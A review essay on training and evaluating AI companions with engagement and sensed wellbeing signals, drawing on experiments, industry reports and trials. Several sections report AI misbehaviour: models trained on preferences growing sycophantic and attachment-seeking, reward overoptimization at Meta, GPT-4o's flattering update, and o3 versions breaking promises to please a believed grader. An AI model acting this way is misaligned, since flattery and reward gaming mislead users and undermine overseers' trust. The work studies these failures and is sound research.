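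In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 on preference ratings from an earlier study. They then brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, to chat with trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. Some of the conversations were about the participants' emotional wellbeing.

People rated the trained models 4 to 6 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. On a 10-point scale, the trained models were also 0.5 points more sycophantic and 0.6 points more relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a social peer, claims shared experiences and encourages emotional connection. Both traits were associated with higher ratings. These changes are far milder than lying or encouraging drug use, but ChatGPT's sycophancy episode in 2025 shows that such tendencies can become a problem in products too.

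Kirk and colleagues also compared participants' stated preferences with their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first or wrote to most. The two indicated the same favourite in only 30% to 39% of cases, while guessing among the four models would give 25%. Behaviour within a chat was therefore a poor guide even to which chatbot people liked, which is much easier to determine than how their lives are going. Participants also rated physiological responses among the least acceptable sources of information for personalization.

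### Rewarding a better mood

A developer might avoid some of these problems by rewarding emotional improvement instead of approval. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did this with simulated users. Each user is a language model with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply it reasons about how the reply made the user feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is

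reward = emotion score at the end of the conversation / 100

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 supportive scenarios with conversations of up to ten turns. Its average score on an emotional support benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended very badly, with an emotion score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. The model kept most of its ability in mathematics and programming.

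But the benchmark's simulated users ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the ones that supplied the reward, so the test mostly measures how well training raised the reward. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to satisfy, the best model's score fell to 59.6. That is still a large improvement, but its size depends a good deal on how the simulated users behave.

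Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through fixed reasoning steps. This makes the scores reproducible, but a simulator can be consistently wrong about how people feel. They argue that the model did not exploit the reward by writing longer replies, but it could still have done so in other ways, such as excessive praise.

Praise and expressions of deep empathy became more common during training, while advice remained rare. This might suit someone who mainly wants to be heard. However, a reward measured only until the conversation ends misses even more of the delayed benefits than one measured over two weeks. The model was also instructed to improve its friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer", which is a questionable goal for a companion whose users may already be isolated.

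In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a companion. They used two reward models, one for empathy and one for sounding human. To create examples of empathy, Gemini 2.5 Pro read human conversations, inferred what each user was like and wrote replies of varying quality. The conversations' original annotators checked its work. During reinforcement learning, the companion received a point only if its reply was judged better than a middling one from Gemini.

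The other reward model learned to tell human messages from machine-written ones. When the team trained it on messages without their context, it relied on style, and the companion produced replies that sounded human but made little sense in the conversation. Adding real and deliberately scrambled conversations to the reward model's training data reduced the problem. Developers can repair a flaw once they notice it, but flaws that affect a user's sleep are harder to notice than flaws visible in the text.

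Zhang and colleagues report that Echo-N1 performs far better than the model it started from and beats a commercial competitor, Doubao 1.5 Character. Their evaluation covers general ability, intelligence and empathy. RLVER's main tests likewise use simulated users and language-model judges. These experiments are decent evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model seem more empathetic, but they do not establish that people feel better after talking to it, either immediately or a month later.

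### Learning to please the grader

In the experiments so far, a model could exploit a reward just by repeating whatever had worked. A more capable model may also work out what the grader (the system that scores its answers) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning.

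Researchers trained two copies of each model version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
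|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The exact figures are uncertain because the documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. At the early stage, both copies broke promises less often than before they read any documents.

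Højmark and colleagues tested coding and alignment tasks, not conversations with companions, and limit their conclusions accordingly. If a companion did develop this tendency, it could exploit a sensed reward without trial and error. A model with information that its score depends on screen time could suggest charging the phone in the kitchen the first time the subject comes up. Such a companion would also be hard to catch, because it would behave well whenever improving the signal also served the user's interests.

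A developer could adapt their method to test a companion, teaching one copy that the grader rewards time outdoors while users want a quiet evening at home, and another copy the reverse. If both copies gave the advice they had been taught the grader rewards, the developer would have a good reason not to release the companion.

### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Simulated users are cheap and let researchers study harmful training without harming anyone. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that reports substantial promise in optimizing language models with them. But a simulated user's approval or emotion score is itself a proxy, and a model trained on it may learn the simulator's quirks.

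Kirk and colleagues checked how closely simulated users match real ones by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. It received the person's demographic details, values and stated preferences, talked to the same four models and ranked them.

| Comparison with a participant's ranking | Rank agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
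| Simulated user reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

Averaged together, the simulated users with their own conversations ranked the four models correctly, so they may be good enough for choosing between chatbots, but they are a poor basis for learning what helps a particular person. They were also much more alike than real people, so a model could do well with all of them and still fail users with unusual needs.

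Real participants were more likely to prefer a model that sought a relationship with them, but simulated participants with their own conversations valued this trait less. A developer who tested a reward only on simulated users could therefore underestimate how strongly real users' feedback would push a companion towards encouraging attachment.

GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and simulators are improving. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to write replies that a judge cannot distinguish from a particular person's. This should make conversations more realistic. However, someone can write "thanks, that helps" and then lie awake until 3 a.m., and a simulator that reproduced the message perfectly would provide no information about their sleep.

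To simulate a sensed reward, researchers would also have to model what people do after they close the app, such as sleeping, seeing a friend or staying at home, and how each of these affects their mood. They would have to build that model from the same evidence as the wellbeing signal, including the weak within-person correlations that Sun and colleagues found. A companion could then perform very well in the simulation by exploiting relationships that do not hold for its actual users.

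## Observation of companions in use

Companies that operate AI companions have little need for simulated users, because millions of real users react to their products every day. Most disclose little about how they use these reactions, but Meta has described its process in unusual detail, and OpenAI has explained how user feedback contributed to a bad update. Both accounts concern signals from inside the chat, which arrive faster and in far greater numbers than changes in sleep or movement. A reward based on passively sensed signals would probably worsen most of the problems they describe.

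### Fifteen versions tuned for engagement

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta tuned the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, they built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. Their main goal was engagement, which they measured in two ways:

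breadth = average share of time periods in which a user engages

depth = average amount of engagement among users who engage at all

The researchers could not train directly on these totals, so they trained reward models to score single replies. The most important one was based on the choices of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers then trained the chat model on the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, and after that with reinforcement learning.

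Every new version went through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. The table shows two of the successes and the failure.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12, part of a product with millions of users, showed the overoptimization that OpenAI's researchers had produced in the laboratory. Before release, it had looked like the best version yet. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But a second win rate, based on internal traffic, had fallen to 43.7%, and the model had started using far more emojis.

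Meta's team responded with a rule to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The next three versions improved engagement again. The rule is sensible, but it is based on a single failure, and there is no particular reason to use 65% for other products or rewards.

Meta could detect the failure because it cared about engagement and could measure it within a week. But the paper reports no measure of users' wellbeing, so an 18% increase in depth could mean that people enjoyed their conversations more or that they stayed up later to finish them.

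A behavior can become more common even when it is left out of the reward. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages.

### Why users' reactions made poor rewards

Meta's team also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give it a thumbs up. These two predictions agreed well with the main reward model, but the team found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning because of four biases. The last column of the table gives an invented counterpart for a sensed signal.

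| Bias | What happened at Meta | Counterpart in a sensed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignored a useful clarifying question and gave the thumbs up to the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions | A talk on Monday leads to a doctor's appointment on Friday, and Friday's chat gets the credit |
| Flattery at endings | Users often gave a thumbs up while saying goodbye, so flattery and good wishes got the credit | Whatever the companion writes just before bedtime gets the credit for a good night's sleep |
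| Uneven label ratios | The share of positive reactions differed between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so the model could score the type of conversation instead of the reply | People who chat about hiking have better scores than people who chat about back pain, so the model rewards talk of hiking |
| Confounding context | The model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation | Someone who was already recovering makes every reply look helpful |

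The last two biases resemble the problem with Ben's hours at home, where a model scored well by recognizing the person. A developer could reduce them by comparing users with themselves and randomizing some of the companion's replies. The first two are harder to fix, because even a thumbs up, which usually comes within minutes, often rewarded the wrong message.

Meta used the two predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the training data. A sensed signal could have a similarly minor role, which would limit the damage from its errors but also its influence on the companion.

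### An update that passed its A/B test

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

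Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 6 on predicted user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins on the main reward alone, but if the developer averages the two scores, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 7, even though the main reward is as accurate as before. A developer who adds a sensed wellbeing signal to an existing reward takes the same risk, even if the signal is reasonably good on its own.

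The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because it measured approval, which the new reward encouraged. A companion trained to lower a predicted PHQ-8 score would likewise do well in an A/B test that compared predicted PHQ-8 scores.

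OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery that people soon tire of, though satisfaction with ChatGPT is not the same as wellbeing.

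### What a companion's replies reveal about its goals

Most companies publish less than Meta or OpenAI. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, tried to work backwards from about 47,000 messages in conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They used a language model to sort users' messages into five types, including two kinds of distress, and the chatbots' replies into seven types, such as practical advice and follow-up questions. Then they applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that would best explain the observed choices. In this method,

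probability of a type of reply ∝ exp(expected long-run value of that reply)

so the replies a chatbot gives most often are the ones it appears to value most.

The chatbots differed most when users described inner distress, such as feeling low without an outside cause. GPT-4.1 gave practical advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika asked follow-up questions 22 points more often than Character.AI.

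GPT-4.1 also changed over four weeks of conversations with the same people. Its rate of follow-up questions in response to inner distress fell by about 8 points a week. Replies that set a boundary, disagreed or referred the user elsewhere became about 4 points more common each week, though disagreement accounted for very little of that increase. Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement, but after a month of distress, suggesting a therapist may well be more useful than asking another question.

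The differences between products are less certain. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study with 110 participants, while users donated the 98 Character.AI and 47 Replika transcripts. People may have brought different problems to each chatbot, and Character.AI's results mix many user-created characters.

The method also cannot recover what a company trained its model to do, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. Training on approval and training on predicted depression scores might both produce a companion that asks many questions, so an outsider with transcripts could not determine whether a developer had used a sensed signal as the reward. On held-out conversations, the inferred policies predicted replies about as well overall as simple counts of which reply usually follows which kind of message, although they did better in rare situations. The policies are therefore best read as careful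 descriptions of behaviour.

### Which products read sensor data

The products that openly read sensor data are mostly health assistants. The wearable makers Whoop and Oura offer language-model coaches that discuss the user's sleep, activity and recovery. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT that can read data from Apple Health and other wellness apps. OpenAI said it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models. Anthropic made a similar promise that month when it announced that Claude could connect to Apple Health and Android's Health Connect.

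No company appears to have said publicly that it trains a companion to improve a measure based on phone or wearable data. This is only weak evidence that nobody does, because companies rarely publish the rewards they train on. A company that promises not to train on health data could still run A/B tests, which can push a product towards a signal.

### Whether heavy users are better off

A companion can record its own use better than any other signal. The record requires no extra sensors, has few gaps and is accurate to the second. Engagement would be a defensible target if people who use companions more were reliably better off, and a developer could penalize it if they were reliably worse off. The two largest studies of Character.AI users have conflicting results.

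*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service. It measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative affect, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who used the service more intensely reported higher wellbeing, but those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than those with other reasons, such as entertainment.

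The coefficient for intensity depended on people's main reason for use. It was about zero (0.30 − 0.31) among people who mainly wanted companionship and 0.30 among everyone else. Intensity of use therefore had almost no association with wellbeing among the people an AI companion is meant for. The near-zero estimate is imprecise, with a margin of roughly 0.25 either way, because only 12% of the sample named companionship as their main reason.

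The measure of intensity also differs from time in the app. It includes how much chatbots are part of someone's daily routine and whether they take pride in using them, which a happy person may be more inclined to report. The positive relation disappeared in an analysis of chat histories that 237 participants donated.

It would be hard for a developer to reward use only when people want something other than company, because those users are difficult to distinguish from users who do want company. About half of the participants described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", including many who said their main reason for using it was something other than company.

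In September 2026 much the same team published a follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of chatbot use at the start had no significant direct relation to wellbeing a year later, but it had a small indirect one. People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to do so a year later, and intense use at that point went with slightly lower wellbeing. This path had a standardized coefficient of −0.03, and the corresponding figures for companionship use and self-disclosure were both −0.02.

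A second path ran through time spent with other people. Use at follow-up had a coefficient of −0.17 with in-person time, which had a coefficient of about 0.14 with wellbeing. Their product is about −0.02, so someone whose use was one standard deviation higher would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this path.

The order of events is also uncertain, because in-person time, wellbeing and current chatbot use all came from the same follow-up survey. A user who became depressed in the spring might have stopped seeing friends and started chatting more, and the data would look the same. The loss of 63% of the participants adds further doubt, because people with low wellbeing were more likely to return and intense users were less likely to. The researchers' statistical correction can only partly make up for this.

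On one platform, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing in the first study and slightly lower wellbeing in the second, which adjusted for how people had felt a year earlier. A developer could therefore use these results to justify either rewarding or penalizing use.

### Selection and cause

One difficulty is that loneliness may lead people to companions. Suppose lonely users start with a loneliness score of 60 and chat for 30 minutes a day, while other users start at 30 and chat for 10 minutes. Suppose each daily minute lowers the score by 0.2 points over a month. The lonely users end at 54 and the others at 28. The lonely users' score is still almost twice as high, even though the companion lowered it three times as much. A developer who looked only at the final scores would conclude that chatting makes people lonely.

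The largest trial of ChatGPT's social effects reduces but does not remove this problem. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

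Participants who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The analysis adjusted for their scores at the start, which would correct the problem in the invented example above. But the researchers did not randomize how long people chatted. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might chat more and feel lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for starting scores cannot account for that.

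Even the comparisons between randomized groups may be somewhat biased. With daily use held constant, both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group. But the type of chatbot also affected daily use, which averaged 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice. Controlling for a variable that the experiment affected can reintroduce selection bias, because people who use text for ten minutes a day may differ from those who use voice for the same time.

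On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change. The accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), defines emotional wellbeing for this research as loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use. These measures matter for an AI companion, but they do not include depression or life satisfaction.

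### Relief today and wellbeing next month

Randomizing access to a companion gives a clearer answer. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments that measured people's loneliness before and after they chatted with an AI companion. A single session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long experiment, the companion reduced loneliness throughout. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

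These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern how people feel around the time of a chat. Results from other trials are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one in which daily texting with another person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. That comparison may have favoured the human partners, since the people texting each other had briefly met in person. The paper also cites a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students without one.

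*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to use the companion Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

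Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives. However, the researchers could not randomize how humanlike people found it, so selection could again explain the association.

The most precise evidence on companion design comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activations of a Llama model to vary how relationship-seeking it was, the trait that training on preferences had strengthened in *PRISM-X*. The most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

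| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Engagingness, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| Engagingness, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
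| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The emotional health score combined measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The narrow interval rules out all but very small average effects over a month, so this is much stronger evidence than a small trial that found no benefit. The warmer versions made conversations more enjoyable and people more attached, but did not improve their emotional health. A one-week A/B test would mainly cover the period when the warmer versions appealed most.

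People found moderate warmth most appealing. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved in more relationship-seeking ways, approaching the level that produced the most attachment in the trial. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be one reason.

The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of developing dependency, because they became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. But there were four combinations of rising or falling attachment and liking, so random variation alone would put about 25% of people in each. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person showed this pattern.

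The main trial shows that a design change can increase a companion's appeal and people's wish to return without improving their depression, anxiety or loneliness. Use is therefore a poor measure of wellbeing when a developer is choosing between designs. The trial does not establish whether using an AI is better than not using one, because everyone in it talked to an AI.

### Facebook's attempt to reward meaningful interactions

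A developer might instead choose a better behavioural signal, one that research links to wellbeing. Facebook tried this in 2018. Its researchers had reviewed evidence that people who actively interact with friends tend to feel better than people who scroll passively. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

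In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Facebook scored posts by the interactions they received. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. The score did not distinguish hostile comments from friendly ones. Before those adjustments, a political post that provoked 20 long, furious comments would earn 600 points, while a holiday photo with 500 likes would earn 500.

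According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers found that the change rewarded outrage, and European political parties told the company they had made their posts more negative because negative posts now reached more people. Three of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms fit this case: the original finding was largely a correlation, the ranking promoted unusually heated discussions, and publishers learned to exploit the score.

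Facebook had another motive besides wellbeing. The documents show that the company was worried about a decline in comments and original posts, which the new score would help to reverse. A companion developer could also be tempted to choose a wellbeing signal that rewards use of its product, such as a measure of "social contact" that counts conversations with the companion.

The leaked documents do not include a randomized test of how the ranking affected users' wellbeing, so they are better evidence of what people saw on Facebook than of how they felt. Facebook also disputed that its ranking was responsible for political division, which had been growing in the United States long before 2018.

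A later change is more informative because it altered a single weight. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. Facebook had rewarded anger for about three years, apparently without increasing activity.

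## Measuring effects, raising alarms and setting limits with sensed data

Facebook kept the angry reaction when it stopped rewarding it. A developer can likewise keep a sensed wellbeing signal without training a companion to improve it. The signal can help the developer compare two versions of the companion, decide which users to check on, or hold back a version that seems to make people worse off.

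### Measuring effects with fewer questionnaires

Suppose a developer wants to know the average PHQ-8 score of 100,000 users. Sensor data gives a predicted score for everyone, and 400 randomly chosen users fill in the questionnaire. The average prediction alone would include any bias in the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct for this with the questionnaires:

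estimate = average prediction for all users + average of (actual score − prediction) among those who answered

Suppose the predictions average 7.0 for all users. Among those who answered, the predictions average 7.1 and the actual scores average 8.2. The correction is the difference of 1.1 points, and adding it to 7.0 gives an estimate of 8.1.

Suppose a new version persuades everyone to charge their phones in the kitchen, which lowers every predicted score by 2 points and changes nobody's mood. The average prediction drops to 5.0. If the developer collects questionnaires from users of the new version, the correction rises from 1.1 to 3.1 and the estimate stays at 8.1. Without those questionnaires, the developer would still be using the old correction, and the estimate would drop to 6.1, falsely indicating an improvement.

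The predictions make the estimate more precise, so the developer needs fewer questionnaires. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when predictions are plentiful,

questionnaires needed ≈ (1 − r²) × usual number

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The table applies this to an A/B test that should detect a difference of one PHQ-8 point with 80% power, assuming a standard deviation of 5.

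| Source of the predictions | r | Saving | Questionnaires per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 393 |
| Distance travelled | 0.25 | 6% | 368 |
| Many phone features | 0.45 | 20% | 313 |
| Phone features and momentary self-reports | 0.67 | 45% | 217 |

The correlations come from the studies by Terhorst and colleagues, and the last two are probably optimistic. The 45% reduction also requires two weeks of daily questions, so it hardly reduces users' effort. A company with a million users would gain little from sending 25 fewer questionnaires. It would need about 6,300 per version to detect a difference of a quarter of a point, and using distance travelled would reduce that number by about 390.

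If the developer measures each user's change over time, the saving depends on the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Sun and colleagues found a within-person correlation of 0.14 for steps, which would give a saving of 2%.

Very poor predictions can add noise to the estimate. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore gives the predictions a weight that shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative, and finds that in large samples the result is essentially never worse than using questionnaires alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that weakly correlated predictions can still make the estimate worse when there are few questionnaires, because the weight itself has to be estimated.

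The more serious problem is that users who answer the questionnaire may differ from those who don't. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses housing prices to show that if answers are missing because of what they would have been, every method gives a biased result, including a plain average of the answers. If depressed users ignore the questionnaire, sensed data will not correct the estimate. The standard method also needs a prediction for everyone, which excludes users without usable sensor data. The model must be trained on other people's data, because using the same answers for training and correction makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

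### Predicting effects that take a year

A two-week test cannot measure how users will feel next year. Economists often handle this kind of delay with a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome expected from a set of short-term measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records how a treatment changes the short-term measures. The second covers people whose short-term measures and long-term outcomes are both known, and it is used to calculate a weight for each measure.

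The hypothetical companion's formula could serve as a surrogate index if researchers had fitted it to PHQ-8 scores a year later. If a new version adds 0.2 hours of sleep and 0.5 hours away from home per day, the predicted effect is

−0.8 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.31 points

This is right only under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing except the treatment explains the difference between the experimental groups. Randomization takes care of this.
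- Surrogacy: among people with the same short-term measures and background, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. A comforting conversation that leaves sleep and movement unchanged breaks this assumption.
- Comparability: the same short-term measures predict the same outcome in both datasets. If the companion's users charge their phones in the kitchen and the people in the second dataset did not, eight hours of "sleep" means different things in the two groups.

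The two datasets alone are not enough to test whether these assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with online advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring time spent on the website would probably reduce the error.

The method can work well. In a Californian job-training experiment, estimates based on records from the first six quarters were close to the actual effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. But those records included employment itself, whereas hours of sleep are not an early measurement of life satisfaction.

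*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 technology platforms and four universities reached a similar view. They agreed that the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the long-term outcome itself, is often hard to beat. For a companion, that would be a wellbeing questionnaire after two weeks. The participants also expected surrogates learned from observational data to be biased, partly because people with more free time are more active both now and later.

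*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day surrogates with 63-day results in 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the surrogates identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were worth launching based on the 63-day results. Overall agreement can be high simply because many tests find no effect by either measure.

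Sigerson and colleagues say that short-term effects rarely reverse in the long term, but that reversals are more common when a platform changes the quality of its content. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. This evidence all concerns engagement and revenue, so it is unclear how often effects on wellbeing reverse. Workshop participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and developers of AI companions have even less past evidence to rely on.

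### How often an alarm would be right

An alarm, by contrast, has to be right about individual users. Müller and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 for American app users and 0.82 for a small group of students. We can use these figures to estimate how an alarm would perform if we assume that risk scores are normally distributed with the same spread among depressed and non-depressed people.

Let the standard deviation be 1 and let the depressed group's average be d higher. The difference between a random depressed person and a random non-depressed one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

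AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For an AUC of 0.57, d is 0.25. For 0.82, it is 1.29.

At a specificity of 80%, 20% of non-depressed people set off the alarm, which puts the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above their average. With an AUC of 0.57, the threshold is 0.59 above the depressed group's average (0.84 − 0.25), and 28% of depressed people exceed it. With an AUC of 0.82, the threshold is 0.45 below the depressed group's average, and 67% exceed it.

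The table shows the result for 1,000 users, 100 of whom are depressed. In the last two rows, every flagged user fills in a PHQ-9, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. These rows assume that the questionnaire's errors are unrelated to the alarm's.

| | Random 20% of users | AUC 0.57 | AUC 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed users flagged | 20 | 28 | 67 |
| Other users flagged | 180 | 180 | 180 |
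| Correct alarms | 10% | 13% | 27% |
| Depressed users found after the PHQ-9 | 17 | 24 | 57 |
| Correct results after the PHQ-9 | 39% | 47% | 68% |

At an AUC of 0.57, the alarm misses 72 of the 100 depressed users, and about seven of every eight alarms are false. Contacting someone's family on that basis would be irresponsible. If the alarm is used to choose who gets a questionnaire, it finds about seven more depressed users than random selection would. Sending the questionnaire to all 1,000 users would find 85, so the alarm is worth having only if asking everyone is too much trouble.

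These figures depend on how the scores are distributed. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* points out that tests with the same AUC can perform differently at a given threshold. Depressed people's scores could plausibly vary more than other people's, since some people sleep more when depressed and others sleep less. If they vary twice as much, the general formula in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, which allows for unequal spreads, gives a sensitivity of 41% for an AUC of 0.57, and 19% of alarms are correct.

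Repeating the alarm every week would not fix it. If errors were independent from week to week, a user who feels fine would get a false alarm every five weeks on average. In practice, someone with unusual phone habits might get one every week. A developer could instead flag changes from each user's own routine, but sensed data only slightly improves predictions based on a person's usual mood, so there is little reason to expect much better alarms.

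### A limit that can only block

Companies that run A/B tests often track measures they aren't trying to improve but don't want to damage. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe Spotify's rule. A success metric, such as minutes of music played, has to improve. A guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, must not fall by more than a set margin.

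For a companion, self-reported wellbeing could be the success metric and predicted PHQ-8 the guardrail, with a margin of 0.3 points. Suppose the predicted score is 0.1 points worse with a new version. If the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25, the version passes because the whole interval is below the margin. If the test was small and the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5, the version fails because the data can't rule out a worsening larger than the margin.

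Adding guardrails makes it harder to release a new version. If ten independent guardrails each have a 90% chance of passing a harmless version, 35% of harmless versions pass them all. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend larger tests as guardrails are added. However, *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) explains that guardrails need no correction for false positives, because an error on a guardrail cannot make a success metric look better.

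Using a sensed signal as a limit instead of a reward greatly weakens the incentive to move it. If the signal is the reward, the version that gets people to put their phones in the kitchen wins by 2 points. With a limit, that version gains nothing from those points, and the developer asks people how they feel to choose among the versions that pass.

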